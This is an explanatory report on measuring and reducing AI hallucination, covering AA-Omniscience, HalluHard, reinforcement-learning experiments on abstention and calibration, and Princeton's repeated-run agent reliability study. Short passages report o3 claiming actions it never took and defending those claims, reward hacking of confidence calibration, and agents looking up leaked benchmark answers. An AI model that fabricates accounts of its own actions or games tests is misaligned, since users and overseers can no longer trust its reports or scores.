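| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 18 |
| Abstained | 5 | 42 |
| Score | 65 | 22 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 16% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 30% |

A model's hallucination rate is the share of the questions it fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A more accurate model can therefore have a higher rate. Suppose model A answers twice as many questions correctly as model B, gives fewer wrong answers, and is wrong about half as often when it answers. If A gives wrong answers to 15 of the 20 questions it fails to get right, its hallucination rate is 75%, which is two and a half times as high as a rate of 30% for B. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for one of Google's models, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions it failed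 to get right. TechRadar noted that the model was also highly accurate.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and still gives the same 18 wrong answers. The number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 60 to 40, so its hallucination rate rises from 30% (18 of 60) to 45% (18 of 40).

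The score avoids this problem, but it is a lenient test of reliability because its one-point penalty makes answering worthwhile for a model that is barely more than 50% sure.

### Results since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, both at 39%, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

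Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to higher accuracy. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 33, although the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the two models at nearly the same accuracy (56% and 55%). The newer model must therefore have gained the extra 20 points by giving about 20 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

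In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 57%, but its score was only 20. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* observed that it had more factual knowledge than its competitors but was less likely to decline to answer when it lacked the knowledge. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and led with a score of 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis.

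In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The new version has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it, and the company warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

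Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists hallucination rates of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three for score, accuracy or low hallucination rate.

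The next table combines the main results. Its columns for wrong answers and hallucination rates are partly based on the same subtraction, so they may be off by a point or more. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
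| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (by April 2026) | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026, version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |

Google's 4% hallucination rate is hard to interpret because a model with little knowledge can also get a low rate by declining to answer most questions. On the old version of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A 4% rate does mean that the model gives a wrong answer to at most 4% of all questions, which is much better than Fable 5.2's 12%. The third-place score on the new version is 64, so neither Google model can score higher than that or have an accuracy above about 66%. If one of them got half of the questions right, about 4% of the answers it gave would be wrong, compared with 13% for Fable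 5.2, but it would also leave many more questions unanswered.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Wrong answers have become less common, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the developer. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 gave 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. That gap is twice the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, which took most of a year.

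Different developers' models also seem to have improved in different ways. Anthropic's models mostly gained knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly fell from 64% to 33%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 46% to 26%. Both roughly halved, so on this test the answers became more reliable about as fast as the models' knowledge grew. But the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. Some of that rise may come from the arithmetic effect described above, and some may come from the remaining questions being harder, but there is no sign that these models got better at identifying questions they couldn't answer correctly.

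Google's improvement between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro came almost entirely from fewer wrong answers at the same accuracy, as OpenAI's had between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini. Such gains can come quickly. Google's leading hallucination rate fell from about 49% to 4% in well under a year, an improvement of more than one nine, though the rates were measured on different questions and coverage may have fallen. If every nine takes the same effort, such jumps need explaining. One possible explanation is that they are one-off gains from training a model to use information it already partly has about its own limits, and that later nines will require it to get better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

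Hallucination on hard questions is not close to being solved. Fable 5.2 would score about −29 if each wrong answer lost nine points, the penalty that suits a 90% confidence threshold. A model that never answered would score zero. This comparison is a little unfair, because Fable 5.2 wasn't told about the penalty and might have abstained more if it had been. Even so, the most knowledgeable model is far from 90% reliability on these questions.

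Developers' incentives are also still mixed. Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. This is better than counting accuracy alone, but it means the arithmetic quirk affects the index too. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5% of the questions, all of which it currently leaves unanswered, its hallucination rate would rise to 75% and its index score would fall by about 0.4 points.

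### Answers with sources

AA-Omniscience questions have short answers, and the model gets one attempt without looking anything up. People who use AI for research or legal work tend to want long answers with references and to ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The prompts require the model to cite a source for every factual claim.

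An automated judge then picks five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one of the paper's examples, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. For programming, it is the share of answers that contain at least one invented package, import or function. The average therefore combines per-claim rates with a per-answer rate.

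| Hallucination rate on HalluHard | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

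These models date from 2025, so the figures are limited evidence of how today's best models would do. Within that generation, larger and newer models generally hallucinated less, which is some evidence against hallucination getting worse as capability improves. GPT-5's average hallucination rate fell from 85% for the smallest version to 72% for the standard one. Reasoning helped OpenAI's models but made no real difference to DeepSeek's. More reasoning was not always better, partly because models that reason for longer tend to write longer answers with more claims.

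Web search mostly fixed the invented references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%. The share with no support in the source fell proportionally less, from 74% to 52%. Opus 4.5 did better, with 30%, but Fan and colleagues point out that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the tools rather than the models, and a developer could remove those without making the model more careful.

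Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later, so errors were not independent, although the simple arithmetic of long tasks assumes they are. Hallucination rates also rose as the conversation went on in the subjects that needed citations, but they fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

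The judge is also a model and can make mistakes. In a check on about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but errors by the judge can't account for failure rates of 50% or more.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about papers and artworks that did not exist than about obscure real ones. They suggest that models have seen a few traces of the obscure works, just enough to prompt a guess. If so, a model that learns a little about many things could become more prone to guessing about them. This may partly explain why hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have not fallen along with the number of wrong answers.

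### What closed-book questions miss

The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. According to Fan and colleagues, the GPT-5 models hallucinate about 1% of the time on LongFact, an older benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search. Standard GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 72% on HalluHard. Neither figure measures how often GPT-5 misleads ordinary users, who ask about both easy and obscure things. Fact-checkers' tests of deployed chatbots come closer to measuring that.

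Closed-book tests, which do not let the model look anything up, also exaggerate how much a lack of knowledge matters in practice. With web search, GPT-5 gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, which leaves almost no room for improvement because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from Google's FACTS benchmark, which has separate closed-book and search tests. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% on the closed-book test and 83.8% on the search test, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% and 73.2%. The gap between the two models shrank from 46 points to 11 when they could search.

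Artificial Analysis still makes a reasonable case for testing memory, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the benchmark, gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A model that has never heard of it might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Recognizing ignorance is also more valuable when a model can search, because it can look up the answer instead of abstaining. A model with good search tools may therefore keep its hallucination rate low while losing much less coverage than the closed-book results suggest.

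With search, a model no longer has to remember a paper, but it does have to read the paper correctly, and the HalluHard results suggest that reading was the harder task in 2025. For AI research, misreading sources is arguably the more worrying failure, because readers take much longer to catch a real reference that doesn't support its claim than a reference that doesn't exist.

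## Experiments on what training does to hallucination

OpenAI trains its o-series reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, but we can't conclude that this training caused o3 to invent more facts than o1, because the two models may differ in other ways. Researchers can test the effect of training more directly with open models, whose weights anyone can download, by comparing a model before and after a particular kind of training. Their experiments suggest that the usual reward for reasoning makes models guess more. Changing the reward reverses much of this effect, but the model then gives fewer correct answers.

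### Training on problems that always have an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, although every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. They then tested the models on word problems that have no answer, for instance because a necessary number is missing. Refusals were uncommon even before this training, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of these problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, and the other three models declined 1% or fewer.

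The way reinforcement learning assigns credit explains the drop. In group relative policy optimization, a widely used version, the model attempts each question several times. Training then makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The size of this push is the reward's distance from the average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. The table shows the push on "I don't know" for groups of four attempts, with positive numbers making abstaining more likely.

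| Four attempts at one question | Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong 0 | Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, one "I don't know" | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| One right, one "I don't know", two wrong | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| One "I don't know", three wrong | 0 | +1.7 |

Under the first reward, abstaining never scores better than answering. If any attempt is right, training makes "I don't know" less likely, and if none is right, all attempts get the same reward and nothing changes. With a penalty for wrong answers, training encourages "I don't know" on questions the model keeps getting wrong and still discourages it on questions the model usually gets right. Shi and colleagues used an older algorithm, which compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward, but the incentive is the same.

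As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 1%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 79% instead of none. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on one set of competition problems. Faulty data may explain some of the loss, because about 13% of o3-mini's rewrites failed a manual check. If a rewrite is still solvable, the model is rewarded for declining a problem it could have solved.

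The habit of declining carried over to factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but their evidence doesn't establish this. All their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the models may also have started declining factual questions they could have answered. The reward also still gave nothing for declining a solvable problem that was too hard, so guessing remained the better policy on those problems.

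### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on false premises, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when asking how much of a drug to give it. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate on mathematics and science, but they correctly abstained 24% less often on average.

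That figure is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because both reasoning models learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models. Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published copy from each stage of post-training, provides better evidence. The first two stages, which used example answers and then preferences between answers, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues also found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, so the more capable model was not more reliable on this measure.

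The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but fail to indicate this in their answers. If that is right, models fail partly because they don't act on their uncertainty, which training should be able to change. Even a system prompt describing when to abstain helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests.

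Reinforcement learning might also teach models to misreport their own work. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It defended these claims when users questioned them. OpenAI's reasoning models did this more than its GPT models. Transluce suggested that a reward for correct final answers gives a model no incentive to describe truthfully how it reached them. It also noted that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it may have made up an answer when users asked about that reasoning. The study compared finished models, so it can't separate these explanations.

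It is less clear whether reasoning training makes models worse at recalling facts. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Models that had learned from worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning did slightly better than their counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that had only reinforcement learning mostly did worse, and one got 16% on TriviaQA, against 45% for its counterpart.

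Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but they didn't count abstentions separately. They also found that models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to get stuck in repetitive loops or give final answers that didn't match their reasoning, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect broken output. The models also came from different developers and had different training data. A survey from January 2026, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, still described the effect of complete training pipelines on hallucination as debated.

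In newer models, the amount of reasoning at the time of use seems to have little effect on hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 4.8% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and between 4.8% and 5.0% at every other setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it, mostly because of questions about causes. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but that giving them a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. Those two results suggest that any harm comes from the training and not from the extra reasoning.

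### Penalizing wrong answers

The most direct test of the incentive argument is to train the same model twice and change only the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two small models from Meta and Alibaba, using a set of factual questions called CRAG. One reward treated "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer. The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

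When answering from memory, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 15% of CRAG questions before training with the first reward and on none afterward. Its share of correct answers rose by 3 percentage points, and its share of wrong answers rose by 13.

The following table shows how the same model performed when it also received search results. The table averages the results for the other three datasets, which the model had not trained on.

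| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with search results | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, before training | 49% | 44% | 8% | 47% |
| CRAG, no credit for abstaining | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| CRAG, penalty for wrong answers | 57% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| Other datasets, before training | 34% | 58% | 8% | 63% |
| Other datasets, no credit for abstaining | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
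| Other datasets, penalty for wrong answers | 40% | 19% | 41% | 32% |

Compared with the other reward, the penalty halved the number of wrong answers on CRAG and lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model was also more cautious on unfamiliar questions, but there accuracy fell by 9 points. The worst case was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Right answers fell from 26% to 15%, and wrong ones from 74% to 16%. The last column shows a smaller improvement than the drop in wrong answers, because much of that drop came from answering fewer questions. When the penalized model did answer, it was still wrong a quarter to a third of the time.

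Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point. A model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) for answering, so it does better to answer only when that exceeds the reward for "I don't know". The second column below shows the resulting confidence thresholds.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
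|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% | 24% |

Moving from the first row to the second removed about 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1 point of right ones. Moving to the third removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers, but also 6 points of right ones. Each avoided error therefore meant losing about 0.15 right answers in the first step and 1.7 in the second. These are three training runs of one small model, so the exact ratio means little. But we would expect this pattern if the model first stopped making its worst guesses and then had trouble distinguishing its remaining errors from its right answers. The pattern also fits the suggestion that the sudden drops in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were one-off gains.

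*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially, and larger models lost less performance than smaller ones. If that continues at larger scales, the experiments on small models overstate how much performance a frontier model would lose.

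### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. The user then decides which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with the reward

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. If an answer is right with probability p, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

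Without the first term, the reward would depend only on calibration, and a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that what it calls "confidence reward hacking" can arise on practical datasets, and identified which rewards avoid it.

HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed some of these paragraphs, trained a model on 20,000 of the questions, and then tested it on six other datasets. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate, and a discrimination score of 50% is no better than guessing.

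| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 40% | 53 points | 54% |
| HotpotQA, standard reward | 63% | 37 points | 50% |
| HotpotQA, reward for confidence | 62% | 3 points | 69% |
| Other datasets, before training | 53% | 40 points | 54% |
| Other datasets, standard reward | 54% | 46 points | 50% |
| Other datasets, reward for confidence | 56% | 21 points | 68% |

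After training with the standard reward, the model's stated confidence was useless for identifying its errors. The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions without much loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved calibration error to 21 points, which is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

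Discrimination matters more for reliability, and it improved much less. At 69%, a user who chose between a right answer and a wrong one by trusting the more confident of the two would still be misled nearly a third of the time. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports an equally sharp fall in calibration error, from 38 to 5 points, for a model that got only about 35% of questions right. Its analysis suggests that the model already had the relevant information internally and that training taught it to express it. If so, this kind of training can bring out what a model knows about its own errors but can't add much to that knowledge.

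### Results from OpenAI

Frontier developers have published fewer experiments that isolate the effect of the reward. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI added conversations designed to test desirable traits to reinforcement learning. The traits included truthfulness and epistemic humility, a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, these conversations made up a small share of the training data, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks of honesty, deception and similar behavior. The benefits extended beyond the domains used in training. But because OpenAI trained several traits together, the result doesn't show how rewarding humility alone would affect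 false answers.

Another OpenAI experiment gives better evidence that models can recognize their own hallucinations. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it broke any rules or took shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that a version of GPT-5 hallucinated in 42% of cases across five hallucination tests and admitted it in 93% of those. It also reported hallucinating in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't.

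The model could evidently detect its own fabrications fairly well, but it still produced them. This supports the view that incentives are partly to blame. However, it may be easier to detect a false answer after writing it than to recognize a guess beforehand. The model also can't confess to errors it doesn't detect, and a confession made after the answer helps only if a person or another program acts on it.

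### Why developers might keep rewarding guesses

The experiments partly support the claim that hallucination is caused by incentives. In Wei and colleagues' study, changing only the reward halved the number of wrong answers, so incentives clearly have a large influence on whether a model answers when it doesn't know. But incentives don't explain why a quarter of the penalized model's answers to familiar questions were still wrong. Fixing those errors would require more knowledge, better reading of sources or a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that ability improved only modestly even when the reward targeted confidence directly.

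Developers also have reasons to keep the old incentive. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the reward that ignored abstention produced the highest accuracy, which is what most leaderboards measure. In its work on confessions, OpenAI says that a single reward has to serve many aims at once, and some training datasets end up rewarding a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. A developer would have to find and change those datasets without harming whatever else models learn from them.

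A fixed penalty can also teach a model to decline every question, a failure that *KARL* (2026) describes as an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model is pushed strongly toward "I don't know" before it has found the right answers it could learn from. Once it always abstains, every attempt earns the same reward and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies the same kind of collapse and proposes a repair. The collapse is a serious drawback for a developer trying to teach a model to solve problems beyond its current ability, because the model has to attempt them many times before it succeeds.

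Some newer methods try to avoid the trap by adjusting the reward for declining to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly. If that chance is 80%, declining earns 0.2, less than the 0.8 the model can expect from answering. If the chance is 20%, declining earns 0.8. The method also reduces the reward for declining when the model declines more often than these estimates justify.

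A fixed penalty also suits only some users, because a wrong answer does less harm where something can check it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trains models to work with an adjustable risk threshold. On hard mathematics problems, the models kept their accuracy at the most permissive setting, and their false answers fell rapidly as the threshold rose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) pursues the same goal and reports that its method largely preserves general capabilities. With such a model, a developer could encourage guessing where wrong answers do little harm and discourage it elsewhere, but someone would still have to choose the right threshold for each use.

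## Tests that run AI agents on the same task many times

A single run can't show whether an agent that completes a task would complete it again. Much of the argument that reliability lags comes from a Princeton study that ran every task repeatedly for this reason. Rabanser and colleagues, who presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score lags behind accuracy, but the lag mostly disappears if we instead measure how often an agent that has succeeded once would succeed again.

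### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent works for an airline and must change bookings or issue refunds in a simulated database while following company policy. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

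Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. Some variation remains, for example from rounding differences and changes in server load. The researchers warn that agents might be less consistent at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

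The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, but without changing its meaning. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

They calculated twelve metrics from these runs. The most important for the debate is outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a p of 0.8, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36.

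| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | Score under the preprint's faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

An agent that always fails a task gets the same perfect score as one that always completes it. The researchers designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

The consistency dimension averages this score with two others: whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is

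1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the same squared penalty that Damani and colleagues built into their training reward. It rewards both calibration and discrimination, which the study also reports separately.

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

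### Corrections to the preprint

Four readers pointed out a statistical mistake in the study's preprint. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the consistency formula compared the estimated variation between runs with the most variation possible at that success rate, but its estimator inflates the variation by a quarter when there are five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so four successes in five runs counted as no more consistent than three.

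The mistaken score was still informative because it amounted to the share of tasks on which all five results agreed, but it was much harsher than intended. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in their post about the preprint, and those figures are not comparable with the corrected ones.

Agents could also find the answers to GAIA questions. One file they could open contained the correct answer, and some folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking. Agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The final version closes these loopholes and fixes some faults that had lowered agents' scores, such as missing software that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Leaked answers would have inflated accuracy and probably consistency, since an agent that looks up the answer gets it right every time. Princeton says the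 general trend held after the corrections and the addition of newer models.

Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a predictability score of 0.56 on the original airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 checked ones. An agent that completes a task correctly and says it is confident will look overconfident if the benchmark marks it wrong.

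### Results by dimension

The next table compares older and newer models from the same companies on GAIA, using scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The two Claude models' scores were identified from the study's descriptions of each model's calibration, so those rows are slightly less certain. The last column shows how much of their normal accuracy the models kept after the researchers reworded the questions.

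| GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33% | 0.58 | 19 points | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 63% | 0.60 | 12 points | 76% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 53% | 0.73 | 29 points | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76% | 0.83 | 21 points | 72% | 86% |
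| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 47% | 0.73 | 37 points | 77% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79% | 0.84 | 21 points | 57% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 69% | 0.84 | 3 points | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 73% | 0.84 | 24 points | 63% | 96% |

Outcome consistency barely changed in the OpenAI and Anthropic models, even though GPT-5.5 got almost twice as many questions right as GPT-5.2. It rose by about 0.1 in Google's models. Across all the models, agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as a weakness in planning.

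They also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Some of this may instead come from the formula for outcome consistency, which counts repeated failure as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest model in the study, answered 13% of GAIA questions correctly. Its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's, mainly because it nearly always failed.

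Calibration generally improved. The exception in the table is Opus 4.7, which was underconfident, a less dangerous fault than overconfidence. But discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, got worse in all four pairs on GAIA, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was not much better than chance. This may be because the newer models no longer make the mistakes that were easiest to notice. If so, the newer model gives users less help in deciding which answers to check, although fewer need checking.

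Discrimination did improve on the airline tasks, from 57% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 72% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. But there are only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points, and a strong model has few failures to test its confidence on.

Scores for robustness to faults are close to the maximum, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, respectively, so all three fail about 10% of the time and only about 2% of calls return an error. The researchers say their tests cover a limited range of the disruptions that agents meet in practice.

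Rewording the tasks hurt performance more than broken tools did. GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its GAIA accuracy when the questions were reworded in a way a person would hardly notice. Newer models lost less: 9% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the airline tasks. The researchers suggest that rewording does less harm there because the agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different web search.

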